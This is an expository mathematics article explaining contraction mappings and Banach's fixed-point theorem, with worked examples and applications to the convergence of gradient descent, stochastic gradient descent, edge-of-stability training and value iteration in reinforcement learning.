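# Contraction mapping arguments for the convergence and stability of AI systems

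## Contraction mappings and Banach's fixed-point theorem

A contraction mapping is a function from a space to itself that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. If the space has no gaps, applying the function repeatedly leads to the same point from any starting point. Stefan Banach published this result in 1922, and it has become a standard tool for proving that an iterative computation converges.

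Many computations in artificial intelligence are iterative in this sense. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns from rewards, repeatedly revises its estimates of future reward, and discounting later rewards makes that revision a contraction. Some neural networks apply the same layers repeatedly to their own output. Developers retrain models on data that earlier versions influenced. In each case, how informative a contraction argument is depends on the space, the distance defined on it, the map, the contraction factor, and what the fixed point represents.

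### Distance, iteration and fixed points

A metric is a rule that gives the distance d(x, y) between any two points of a space. Distances are never negative, and only the distance from a point to itself is zero. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The points can be numbers, tables of values, the weights of a neural network or probability distributions.

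Iterating a map T from a starting point x₀ produces the sequence xₖ₊₁ = T(xₖ). A fixed point of T is a point x* with T(x*) = x*. If T is continuous and the iterates converge, their limit is a fixed point.

Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* works through in detail an example that can be tried on a pocket calculator. Starting from 0, with the calculator set to radians, repeated presses of the cosine key give 1, then 0.5403, then 0.8576, and 0.7390 after 22 presses. The values converge to about 0.73909, the only number that equals its own cosine. Between 0 and 1, the slope of the cosine is at most sin 1 ≈ 0.8415 in absolute value, so the cosines of two numbers in that interval are at most 0.8415 times as far apart as the numbers themselves. The cosine is therefore a contraction on the interval, with contraction factor q ≈ 0.8415. It is not a contraction on the whole real line, because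 its slope reaches 1 in absolute value at some points, so no factor below 1 works for every pair of numbers.

A space has no gaps, or is complete, if every Cauchy sequence in it has a limit that also belongs to the space. A Cauchy sequence is one whose points eventually all lie within any chosen distance of one another, however small. The real line is complete, and so is any closed interval. The rational numbers are not complete, because the decimal approximations 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on form a Cauchy sequence whose limit, √2, is not rational.

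### The theorem and its proof

Banach's theorem runs as follows. Let T map a non-empty complete metric space to itself, and suppose there is a number q, at least 0 and below 1, such that

d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ q · d(x, y) for all points x and y.

Then T has exactly one fixed point x*, and the iterates xₖ converge to x* from every starting point x₀.

Banach originally proved the theorem only for complete normed spaces, now called Banach spaces. He presented his doctoral dissertation in Lvov in June 1920 and published its results two years later (Jachymski, Jóźwik and Terepeta, 2024, *The Banach Fixed Point Theorem*). Renato Caccioppoli extended the theorem to all complete metric spaces in 1930. L. E. J. Brouwer had already shown that every continuous map of a closed ball into itself has a fixed point, but his proof gave no way to find it, and there could be more than one. Banach's theorem makes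 a much stronger assumption about the map, but it guarantees a unique fixed point and gives a procedure for finding it.

The proof takes four steps.

1. *Successive distances shrink geometrically.* Each step of the iteration is the image under T of the step before, so it is at most q times as long. Hence d(xₖ₊₁, xₖ) ≤ qᵏ · d(x₁, x₀).
2. *The sequence is Cauchy.* For m > k, the triangle inequality bounds the distance from xₖ to xₘ by the sum of the steps between them, which is at most (qᵏ + qᵏ⁺¹ + …) · d(x₁, x₀). The geometric series adds up to qᵏ/(1 − q), and this tends to zero as k grows. Because the space is complete, the sequence has a limit x* in it.
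3. *The limit is fixed.* A contraction is continuous, so T(xₖ) tends to T(x*). But T(xₖ) is just xₖ₊₁, which tends to x*. Therefore T(x*) = x*.
4. *There is only one.* If x* and y* are both fixed, then d(x*, y*) = d(T(x*), T(y*)) ≤ q · d(x*, y*). With q below 1, that is possible only if the distance is zero.

### How far the iteration still has to go

The second step of the proof contains an error bound as well. Let m grow without limit and the inequality becomes

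d(xₖ, x*) ≤ qᵏ/(1 − q) · d(x₁, x₀).

This is called the a priori bound because we can compute it from q and the length of the first step, before running the rest of the iteration. With q = 0.9 and a first step of length 1, the remaining error after 44 steps is at most 0.9⁴⁴/0.1, or about 0.097. With the same first step, the bound falls below 0.1 after 5 steps if q = 0.5, 688 steps if q = 0.99, and 9,206 steps if q = 0.999. Moving q closer to 1 weakens the bound in two ways, since qᵏ falls more slowly and the multiplier 1/(1 − q) is larger. The bound can't be improved in general, because it holds with equality for the map that sends x to qx + b.

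A second bound uses the latest step in place of the first:

d(xₖ, x*) ≤ q/(1 − q) · d(xₖ, xₖ₋₁).

This bound is a posteriori, so it can be computed only as the iteration proceeds, but it is usually much tighter than the a priori bound. For cosine iterated from 0, Conrad finds that the a priori bound first guarantees an error below 0.001 at step 51, and the a posteriori bound at step 22. The true error is already that small at step 16. The a posteriori bound also shows why a small last step is weak evidence of convergence when q is near 1. With q = 0.99, an iteration that has just moved by 0.01 may still be 0.99 away from its limit.

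### What fails without each hypothesis

The theorem requires one factor q below 1 that works for every pair of points, so it is not enough that every distance shrinks. For example, the map x ↦ x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards multiplies the distance between x and y by 1 − 1/(xy), which is always less than 1. Yet the map has no fixed point, because 1/x is never zero. The theorem doesn't apply because the multiplier approaches 1 as x and y grow, so no single q works for all pairs. Starting from 1, the iterates pass 100 within 5,000 steps, and they keep growing without limit even though each step is by then shorter than 0.01.

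Compactness avoids this problem. In Euclidean space, a compact set is closed and bounded, which rules out escape to infinity. On a compact space, a map that strictly shrinks every distance has a unique fixed point, and its iterates converge there. Cobzaş (2015), in *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces*, traces this result to Nemytskii in 1936. Unlike Banach's theorem, it gives no error bound, and convergence may be arbitrarily slow.

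If the factor is allowed to equal 1, the theorem's conclusions can fail even on a compact space. NTNU's *Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and Applications* gives two simple examples on the real line: the map x ↦ x + 1 preserves all distances and has no fixed point, and the identity map has infinitely many. The map x ↦ −x on the compact interval [−1, 1] has exactly one fixed point, at 0, but an iteration that starts at any other x alternates between x and −x forever.

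The theorem also requires completeness, because a contraction on an incomplete space may have no fixed point. For example, halving is a contraction with factor 0.5 on the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 left out. The iterates 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... approach 0, which is not in the space, so the map has no fixed point there. The missing point can also lie inside the interval. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) gives the example of the map that sends x to (1 − x²)/2 on the rational numbers between 0.3 and 0.6. This map contracts with factor 0.6, but its iterates approach √2 − 1, which is irrational and therefore not in the space.

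Completeness is sufficient but not necessary for every contraction on a metric space to have a fixed point. Cobzaş describes an incomplete space with this property, the graph of sin(1/x) for 0 < x ≤ 1. But Hu proved that a metric space is complete exactly when every contraction on every non-empty closed subset has a fixed point.

The requirement that T map the space into itself is easily overlooked. Halving is a contraction on the closed interval from 1 to 2, which is complete, but it sends 1 to 0.5, so the iteration leaves the region where the contraction was checked. In practice, much of the work is finding a region that is small enough for the map to contract there and that no iterate leaves. For example, Newton's method for √3 replaces x with (x + 3/x)/2. Near 0, this map sends neighbouring points far apart, but for x ≥ 1.5 it contracts with factor 0.5. Its output there is always at least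 √3, so the iterates stay in that range.

### Contraction depends on the metric

Whether a map is a contraction depends on both the map and the metric. For example, the linear map given by the matrix A with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) is not a contraction in the Euclidean distance, because it sends (0, 1), which has length 1, to (2, 0.5), which has length about 2.06. It is not a contraction in the sup norm either, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry, because it sends (1, 1), which has norm 1, to (2.5, 0.5), which has norm 2.5.

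If we measure the first entry in units ten times as large, the size of (v₁, v₂) becomes s, the larger of |v₁|/10 and |v₂|. The new first entry is 0.5v₁ + 2v₂, and a tenth of its absolute value is at most 0.5s + 0.2s = 0.7s. The new second entry is at most 0.5s in absolute value. So the same matrix contracts with factor 0.7 in the reweighted norm. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, give the general test: a positive vector of weights η yields the factor ℓ whenever |A|η ≤ ℓη in every entry, where |A| is the matrix of absolute values. Here η is (10, 1). Larger first weights bring the factor closer to 0.5, but it never reaches 0.5.

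The spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is 0.5. No norm can give a contraction factor below the spectral radius, but if the spectral radius is below 1, some norm gives a factor below 1. Lecture notes from WIAS, a mathematics institute in Berlin, use this to prove that a linear iteration converges from every starting point exactly when its spectral radius is below 1.

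The change of norm hides the early behaviour. Under repeated application of A, the first entry of (0, 1) goes 0, 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.625, and then decays quickly. The reweighted distance falls at every step, but the vector's ordinary size doubles before it declines. In the sup norm, the bound after k steps is 10 · 0.7ᵏ times the starting size, which guarantees no reduction until k = 7. If the ordinary size matters, as it may for a voltage or an update to a model, a proof of contraction in another norm still permits a large temporary increase.

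Another way to handle such a map is to consider several steps at once. Conrad proves that if T applied N times is a contraction on a complete space for some N, then T itself has a unique fixed point and its iterates converge to it. The matrix A meets this condition even in the sup norm, because its fifth power has a contraction factor of 21/32, about 0.66.

### Global contraction, nonexpansive maps and local attraction

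Banach's theorem concerns global contraction, where one factor holds for the whole space. Two weaker properties are also common, and it matters which of the three a paper proves.

A nonexpansive map never increases distances but may not shrink them, so its iterates may continue to depend on where they started. Davydov and Bullo point out that a system which conserves some quantity, such as the total amount of fluid in a network of tanks, cannot contract, because trajectories that start with different totals always keep different totals. For systems that evolve in continuous time without increasing distances, they report that either every trajectory is unbounded, or every trajectory is bounded and at least one equilibrium exists. This result does not determine whether the system settles at an equilibrium, or at which one.

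The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) calls a fixed point locally stable if the iterates converge to it from every starting point in some open region around it. A fixed point in the interior of the map's domain is locally stable if the map is differentiable at that point and the matrix of derivatives there has spectral radius below 1. This is the usual test, and it goes back to Ostrowski, whose theorem is the starting point of *Estimating the radius of an attraction ball* (Catinas, 2009).

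The link to contraction is again a well-chosen norm. Let J be the matrix of derivatives at the fixed point, and let s be a number between its spectral radius and 1. The new norm of a vector v is the largest value of ‖Jⁿv‖/sⁿ over all n ≥ 0. When v is replaced by Jv, each term becomes s times the next one, so J multiplies the new norm by at most s. If the derivatives vary continuously, the map then contracts on a small enough ball around the fixed point, with a factor only slightly larger than s. *Flux-Matched Poisson Iteration for Generated Jacobian Equations* (2026) uses this construction to prove that a method for solving certain differential equations converges. In the original norm, the resulting bound has an extra constant C in front of the shrinking power, like the 10 in the bound for the matrix A.

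Ostrowski's theorem does not specify how close to a fixed point is close enough for the iteration to converge, so Catinas set out to estimate the radius. Repeatedly squaring a number shows why the radius matters. The squaring map has a fixed point at 0, where its slope is 0, the best possible result for the local test. But it has another fixed point at 1, where the slope is 2. Ten squarings take 0.99 to below 0.0001 and 1.01 to above 26,000.

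### Bessaga's converse

A map that does not seem to be a contraction can become one under a different metric. Czesław Bessaga proved in 1959 that if a map T from any set to itself has exactly one fixed point and no cycles of two or more points, then for every q between 0 and 1 there is a complete metric on the set in which T is a contraction with factor q.

Conrad notes that doubling a number satisfies Bessaga's hypothesis, because 0 is the only fixed point of doubling and of each of its iterates. There is therefore a complete metric on the real numbers in which doubling is a contraction and the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, ... converges to 0. So if we know only that a map contracts in some unspecified metric, we can infer hardly anything about where its iterates go in the usual metric. Knowing the contraction factor without the metric doesn't help either, because Bessaga's theorem provides a suitable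 metric for any factor between 0 and 1.

More useful converses relate the constructed metric to the original one. Cobzaş reports a theorem of Leader that T is a contraction in some metric with the same convergent sequences as the original if and only if T is continuous and its iterates converge to the fixed point from every start, uniformly near that point. This rules out doubling, but it doesn't show how many steps are needed to reach a given accuracy. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) provides a step count. For a chosen accuracy, it constructs a metric in which being near the fixed point implies being near it in the original distance, so a step count in the new metric carries over to the original. The test case is the power method, a standard way to compute the leading eigenvector of a matrix. The method doesn't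 contract in any of the usual norms, but the paper gives a distance in which it contracts at the best possible rate.

However, their proof of the general theorem is not constructive, and it assumes that the iteration converges. So a suitable metric exists for every well-behaved convergent iteration, but the proof does not help find one when it is not yet known whether the iteration converges.

### When the map is slightly wrong

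In applications the map on paper is rarely the map that runs. Rewards are estimated with some error, a network approximates a function imperfectly, a computer rounds. Contraction limits the damage. Let T be a contraction with factor q and fixed point x*, and let S be another map, with a fixed point y*, such that T(z) and S(z) are never more than ε apart. Then

d(x*, y*) ≤ ε/(1 − q).

The proof uses the triangle inequality once. Because both points are fixed, d(x*, y*) = d(T(x*), S(y*)). This is at most d(T(x*), T(y*)) + d(T(y*), S(y*)), and so at most q · d(x*, y*) + ε. Solving for the distance gives d(x*, y*) ≤ ε/(1 − q). The bound, which has a computer-checked proof in *Contracting maps* from the formal mathematics library mathlib3, requires S to have a fixed point but not to be a contraction. The bound is tight, since on the real line the maps that send x to qx and to qx + ε have fixed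 points exactly ε/(1 − q) apart.

An error of 0.01 in the map can move the fixed point by 0.1 when q = 0.9 and by 1 when q = 0.99. Moving q closer to 1 therefore magnifies errors by the same factor as it slows convergence.

The argument extends to an iteration whose error changes at every step, even if that iteration has no fixed point. If each new point lies within ε of the point T would give, its distance to x* is at most ε plus q times the previous distance. After many steps the iterates must be within about ε/(1 − q) of x*, though they may keep moving within that region indefinitely.

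Suppose the map changes at every step, always with contraction factor q, and each map differs from the previous one by at most ε. By the perturbation bound, the fixed point moves by up to ε/(1 − q) per step. Because each iteration closes only part of the gap, the iterate can trail the fixed point by up to ε/(1 − q)² in the long run. For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1, ten times the bound for a fixed map with an error of ε. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* (Bullo, Coogan and colleagues) proves the counterpart for continuous-time systems, where the lag is likewise proportional to the speed of the change and inversely proportional to the square of the contraction rate.

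## Gradient descent: when training is a contraction

Gradient descent, the basic method for training a neural network, repeats one map many times. The points of the space are parameter vectors w, each listing every adjustable number in the model. The loss f(w) measures how badly the model fits its training data, and the gradient ∇f(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One training step applies the map

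G(w) = w − η∇f(w),

where the step size η, also known as the learning rate, is a positive number that the developer chooses. The fixed points of G are the points where the gradient is zero. These include the minima of the loss, but also its maxima and its saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

### The contraction factor of one step

Whether G contracts depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f, has as its eigenvalues the curvatures of the loss in a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose that all of them lie between two positive numbers μ and L, everywhere in the space. Such a loss is strongly convex: it is shaped like a bowl and has a single minimum. For any two parameter vectors v and w,

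G(v) − G(w) = (I − ηH)(v − w),

where I is the identity matrix and H is the average of the Hessian along the line from w to v. The eigenvalues of H also lie between μ and L. A component of v − w in a direction with curvature λ comes out multiplied by 1 − ηλ, and this number is largest in absolute value at one end of the range. In the Euclidean distance, G therefore has the factor

q = max(|1 − ημ|, |1 − ηL|),

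which is below 1 exactly when η is below 2/L.

If μ = 1 and L = 10, a step size of 2/11 makes both terms equal to 9/11, so q ≈ 0.82, the smallest value any step size can give. With a step size of 0.25, the two terms are 0.75 and 1.5. On a quadratic loss with these curvatures, the error in the shallow direction then shrinks by a quarter at each step, but an error of 1 in the steep direction becomes −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 and so on, and its size exceeds 57 after ten steps.

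The best possible contraction factor is (L − μ)/(L + μ), so training slows as the ratio of L to μ grows. Cutting the error bound tenfold takes 12 steps when the ratio is 10 and 1,152 steps when it is 1,000.

Without strong convexity, gradient descent is no longer a contraction. In a flat direction the multiplier is exactly 1, and the loss may have a whole line of minima. In a direction of negative curvature the multiplier is 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds 1 for every step size. Davydov and Bullo report that in the limit of infinitely small steps, contraction in the Euclidean distance is equivalent to strong convexity.

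### Why noisy gradients stop short of the minimum

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over all the training data, so developers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch. Consider a one-dimensional loss aw²/2 whose gradient estimates carry independent noise with mean zero and variance s². Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa and then adds fresh noise of variance η²s². The variance V of w stops changing when V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²s², which gives

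V = ηs²/(a(2 − ηa)).

The iterates never settle at the minimum, because even there the next batch pushes them off it. With a = s = 1 and a constant step size of 0.1, they scatter around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A smaller constant step size reduces the scatter but slows convergence. For example, a step size of 0.001 cuts the standard deviation to about 0.022 but raises the contraction factor from 0.9 to 0.999.

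The perturbation bound ε/(1 − q) is too loose here. If the noise never exceeds s in size, then ε = ηs and 1 − q = ηa, so the bound is s/a regardless of the step size η. The bound covers even noise that always pushes in the same direction. Random pushes partly cancel, so the scatter shrinks with the square root of η.

Banach's theorem still applies, but to probability distributions. Suppose two SGD runs start from different points and draw the same batches. In this example, the noise terms cancel in the difference between the runs, which shrinks by the factor 1 − ηa at every step. So the map from the distribution of w at one step to its distribution at the next is a contraction in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses such paired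 runs to prove that SGD with any constant step size below 2/L has a unique stationary distribution. For smooth, strongly convex losses, *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (Seo, 2026) proves that this distribution, rescaled by the square root of the step size, is close to a Gaussian.

*Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) shows that both the scaling and the Gaussian shape depend on strong convexity. Under the loss w⁴, which has zero curvature at its minimum, the scatter shrinks only like the fourth root of the step size, so reducing it tenfold requires steps 10,000 times smaller.

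### Replacing one training example

Contraction also limits how much a trained model depends on any single training example. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses this limit to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source.

Their argument compares two data sets of n examples that differ in one example. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every test example, the expected losses of the two resulting models differ by at most ε. The expected gap between training error and test error is then also at most ε. We can see this by replacing one training example with a fresh one from the same source and retraining. The fresh example is test data for the original model and training data for the retrained one, and by stability the two models' expected losses on it differ by at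 most ε.

To prove that SGD is stable, Hardt and colleagues run it on both data sets with the same random choices and follow the distance between the two parameter vectors. Suppose that each step uses one example, that the loss on every example is strongly convex, and that no gradient is longer than B. Most steps use an example that the data sets share, and these multiply the distance by at most 1 − ημ. With probability 1/n a step uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2ηB. The expected distance therefore never exceeds 2B/(μn), the perturbation bound again with ε = 2ηB/n. Since the loss changes by at most B per unit of distance, SGD is uniformly stable with

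ε = 2B²/(μn),

however long training lasts. For B = 1, μ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the expected gap is at most 0.004. The proof needs a step size of at most 1/L and keeps the parameters inside a bounded region, because a strongly convex loss has arbitrarily long gradients far from its minimum.

If the losses are only convex, the steps are nonexpansive and the additions accumulate, so the bound becomes 2B²/n times the sum of all step sizes. If B = 1, ten passes over the same 50,000 examples with a step size of 0.1 give a bound of 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. For non-convex losses, steps on shared examples can also increase the distance between the two runs. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound by making the step size shrink at least as fast as c/t at step t. SGD usually takes many steps before it meets the example that differs, and by then the steps are small. Up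 to constants, the bound after T steps is T^(1 − 1/(Lc+1))/n.

A small gap does not imply a low error, because a method that ignores its data is perfectly stable but can still have a high error. The theorem also does not cover new data from a different source, as happens when a deployed model changes the data it is later retrained on.

### Why a neural network has many fixed points

A small network with two hidden units can compute v₁ tanh(u₁x) + v₂ tanh(u₂x) from an input x. With u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −1), its output is tanh(x) − tanh(3x). Swapping the two units gives u = (3, 1) and v = (−1, 1), a different point in parameter space with the same output for every x. If one of these points is a minimum of the loss, so is the other, and both are fixed points of G.

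A contraction has only one fixed point, so G is not a contraction. This uniqueness holds in every metric, so reweighting the parameters cannot help here as it did for the matrix in the previous section. Bessaga's theorem does not help either, because it assumes a single fixed point. The argument fails only for minima where all interchangeable units have identical weights, and a network with such weights can do no more than a network with a single unit in each hidden layer. If a network at a minimum has a layer of 200 distinct units, reordering them gives more than 10³⁷⁴ different minima.

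The point halfway between the two small networks has u = (2, 2) and v = (0, 0), and its output is zero everywhere. If the data come from tanh(x) − tanh(3x), the loss is zero at both networks and positive at the halfway point, so it is not convex.

Treating reordered networks as the same point would not restore uniqueness. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, notes that the symmetries of large networks typically join their minima into continuous surfaces. The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 is a small example. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, so G leaves it fixed. The curvature across the curve is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 9.1 at (3, 1/3). With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent is stable only where this curvature is below 4, so it converges to the curve near (1, 1) but moves away from it near (3, 1/3). The step size thus affects which minima training can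 reach, and the starting point determines which of those it does reach.

Gradient descent on a non-convex loss may still contract locally. According to Davydov and Bullo, it contracts near a minimum if and only if the loss is strongly convex there. Experiments suggest that training mostly takes place outside such regions.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with exact gradients and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, was trained to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a step size η of 0.01, the stability threshold 2/η is 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as they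 would on a quadratic loss. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over long stretches.

In this regime the multiplier 1 − ηλ along the steepest direction stays near −1, which is the multiplier of the map x ↦ −x. When the experimenters cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness climbed again until it reached the new threshold. Small enough steps keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout training, but training then takes far more steps. For VGG, an image-recognition network, the sharpness would have peaked at about 2,228, so a stable run needed at least 16,622 steps, whereas a run with a step size of 0.16 finished in 329.

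Later work explains why the swings do not grow without limit. Let x be the current displacement along the steepest direction and S the sharpness. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2023 result by Damian and others that the gradient at this displacement contains an extra term, ½x²∇S. The ordinary restoring force changes sign with x and averages out over a swing, but the extra term keeps pushing the parameters towards lower sharpness. Larger swings push harder, until the sharpness falls below 2/η and the swings die down. Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path, the central flow, which follows the gradient downhill while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. In the paper's experiments, the central flow tracked the real training runs closely.

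The derivation of the central flow is informal. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, recovers the flow as the limit of gradient descent in a valley whose sides are made increasingly steep, but he presents this result as a well-supported conjecture. The result assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and he notes artificial examples where it does not.

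Litman asks why the curvature reaches the threshold at all. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it. Then the loss changes by exactly

f(wₖ₊₁) − f(wₖ) = −‖dₖ‖²(2 − ηrₖ)/(2η).

The sum of the left side over a whole run cannot exceed the total change in loss. If the loss stays bounded, either the squared steps have a finite sum and the gradient tends to zero, or the average of rₖ, weighted by squared step length, tends to 2/η. This leaves open why the steps don't shrink to zero in some flatter region first. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also regard the initial rise in sharpness as unexplained.

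Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, find that with small batches the sharpness of the full loss settles below 2/η, and further below it as batches get smaller. The curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η instead. They also distinguish this effect from the ordinary scatter of SGD. A larger step size only widens an oscillation caused by noise, but it makes the parameters leave the valley when curvature causes the oscillation.

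In the largest test so far, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 language-model training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. Most runs trained near the stability threshold for long periods, except with small batches or after a large enough cut in the step size. The usual schedule held the step size constant for about three-quarters of training, so Hardt and colleagues' non-convex bound does not cover it. Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout, usually less than a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. Even runs that have moved away from the threshold therefore have directions in which a step moves nearby parameter vectors farther apart.

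### Weaker guarantees

Without contraction, the standard guarantee for a non-convex loss is that the gradient becomes small. If the curvature along the path never exceeds L and the step size is 1/L, then by Litman's formula, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). If the loss can fall by at most D in total, at least one of the first K gradients has squared length at most 2LD/K. For L = 10 and D = 1, 2,000 steps guarantee a gradient no longer than 0.1, and guaranteeing one no longer than 0.01 takes 200,000 steps. The point with that gradient may be near a saddle or a poor local minimum, and a different start may lead to a different point.

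The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition gives a stronger conclusion. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) treats it alongside convexity. The condition requires ½‖∇f‖² to be at least μ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. Every stationary point is then a global minimum, and with a step size η of at most 1/L, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − ημ per step. The loss converges geometrically even though two runs may end at different minima. The example (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 satisfies the condition in any region where w₁² + w₂² ≥ μ, but fails it at the origin, a saddle point.

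Both guarantees assume a step size safely below 2/L, an assumption that training at the edge of stability violates. The nearest substitute in that regime is the central flow, along which the loss falls steadily. Experiments and formal calculation support this account, but there is no general convergence theorem for it.

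## The Bellman operator and value iteration

In reinforcement learning, discounting provides a global contraction, which neural-network training lacks. If a program knows the rules of its environment and can store one number for every state, it can start from any initial guess and compute the best way to act.

### A two-state example

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment in which an agent acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the expected reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability P(s′|s, a) that s′ is the next state, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, and the return is the sum of all the discounted rewards.

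Consider a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine can only run, which earns 4 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. The owner of a worn machine can run it, which earns 1 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which costs 2 and makes it good by the next step. Let γ = 0.9.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. If the owner never repairs, a worn machine earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A good machine is worth about 15.45 under the same policy. The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π. For the policy of never repairing, Qπ(worn, repair) = −2 + 0.9 · 15.45 ≈ 11.91. This is more than the 10 from never repairing, so repairing a worn machine once would be an improvement.

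Value iteration finds the best policy without comparing policies one by one. It starts from any table V₀ with a number for each state. In each round, the new value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next state, taken from the old table. For the machine, one round computes

Vₖ₊₁(good) = 4 + 0.9 · (0.5 Vₖ(good) + 0.5 Vₖ(worn)),

Vₖ₊₁(worn) = max(1 + 0.9 Vₖ(worn), −2 + 0.9 Vₖ(good)).

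Starting from zero, the values develop as follows.

| Round | Good | Worn | Difference | Better action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | run |
| 2 | 6.25 | 1.90 | 4.35 | run |
| 3 | 7.67 | 3.63 | 4.04 | repair |
| 4 | 9.08 | 4.90 | 4.18 | repair |
| 5 | 10.29 | 6.17 | 4.12 | repair |
| 44 | 21.20 | 17.06 | 4.14 | repair |
| limit | 21.38 | 17.24 | 4.14 | repair |

With this start, Vₖ is the best expected return when k steps remain. A repair doesn't raise the expected return over two steps, but it does over three.

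### Why the Bellman operators contract

The points of the space are tables V of bounded values, one for each state, and the distance between two tables is the sup norm of their difference. This space is complete. The Bellman operator for a fixed policy π, written Tπ, and the one for optimal choice, T, are

(TπV)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)],

(TV)(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)].

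Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s under the policy. The value function Vπ is a fixed point of Tπ, because a return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Value iteration repeatedly applies T.

Suppose two tables U and V differ by at most δ in every state. The rewards cancel in TπU − TπV, so its value in each state is γ times a weighted average of the differences between U and V. That average is at most δ in absolute value, so TπU and TπV differ by at most γδ in every state.

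For T we also need to know that taking a maximum does not expand distances. Let f(a) and g(a) be the bracketed expressions computed from U and from V. They differ by at most γδ for every action. If a is the best action under f, then

max f − max g ≤ f(a) − g(a) ≤ γδ,

and swapping f and g gives the same bound in the other direction. So T is also a contraction with factor γ. No smaller factor is possible in the sup norm, since adding a constant c to every entry of V adds exactly γc to every entry of TV. Kadurha, Moutouo and Gaba (2025), in *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms*, give the corresponding operators and the same kind of proof for Q-functions, where the table has one entry for each pair of state and action.

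By Banach's theorem, T has a unique fixed point V*. The proof that V* is the value of the best policy also uses monotonicity, which means that if U ≤ V in every state, then TU ≤ TV and TπU ≤ TπV. For any policy π, V* = TV* ≥ TπV*, and applying Tπ repeatedly gives V* ≥ Vπ. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state satisfies TπV* = V*, so its value is V*.

*Contractive Models*, a chapter from a textbook by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, has an example in which this second part of the argument fails. Restated for rewards, with a factor of 0.9, the example has two states. In the second, the agent can choose a value of either 0 or −100. In the first, it can choose either 1 plus 0.9 times that state's own value, or −0.9 times the value of the second state. The optimality operator is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, which gives the first state a value of 10.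 But a policy that accepts −100 in the second state gets 90 in the first, so the fixed point isn't the optimum.

### Blackwell's conditions and their history

In 1965 David Blackwell gave two conditions that make it unnecessary to compare maxima. An operator T on bounded functions with the sup norm is a contraction with factor γ if it is monotone and if

T(V + c) ≤ TV + γc for every V and every constant c ≥ 0.

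To prove this, suppose U and V are a distance δ apart. Then U ≤ V + δ, so the two conditions give TU ≤ T(V + δ) ≤ TV + γδ. Exchanging U and V gives TV ≤ TU + γδ, so TU and TV are at most γδ apart.

The conditions are convenient when there are infinitely many states. Rauch and Toda (2023), in *Visualizing the Contraction Mapping Theorem*, apply them to Robinson Crusoe, who decides each season how many of his potatoes to eat and how many to plant. Both conditions are easy to check from the formula for his Bellman operator. Rauch and Toda also start value iteration from an upside-down sine curve, and it still converges to the right value function. Finding a suitable space of functions is harder. If Crusoe's utility is the logarithm of what he eats, it has no lower bound, and the theorem for bounded functions does not apply. If utility is unbounded only from above, the theorem can still be used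 as long as every sufficiently large planting yields a harvest smaller than itself. The stock then stays within a bounded interval, on which utility is bounded.

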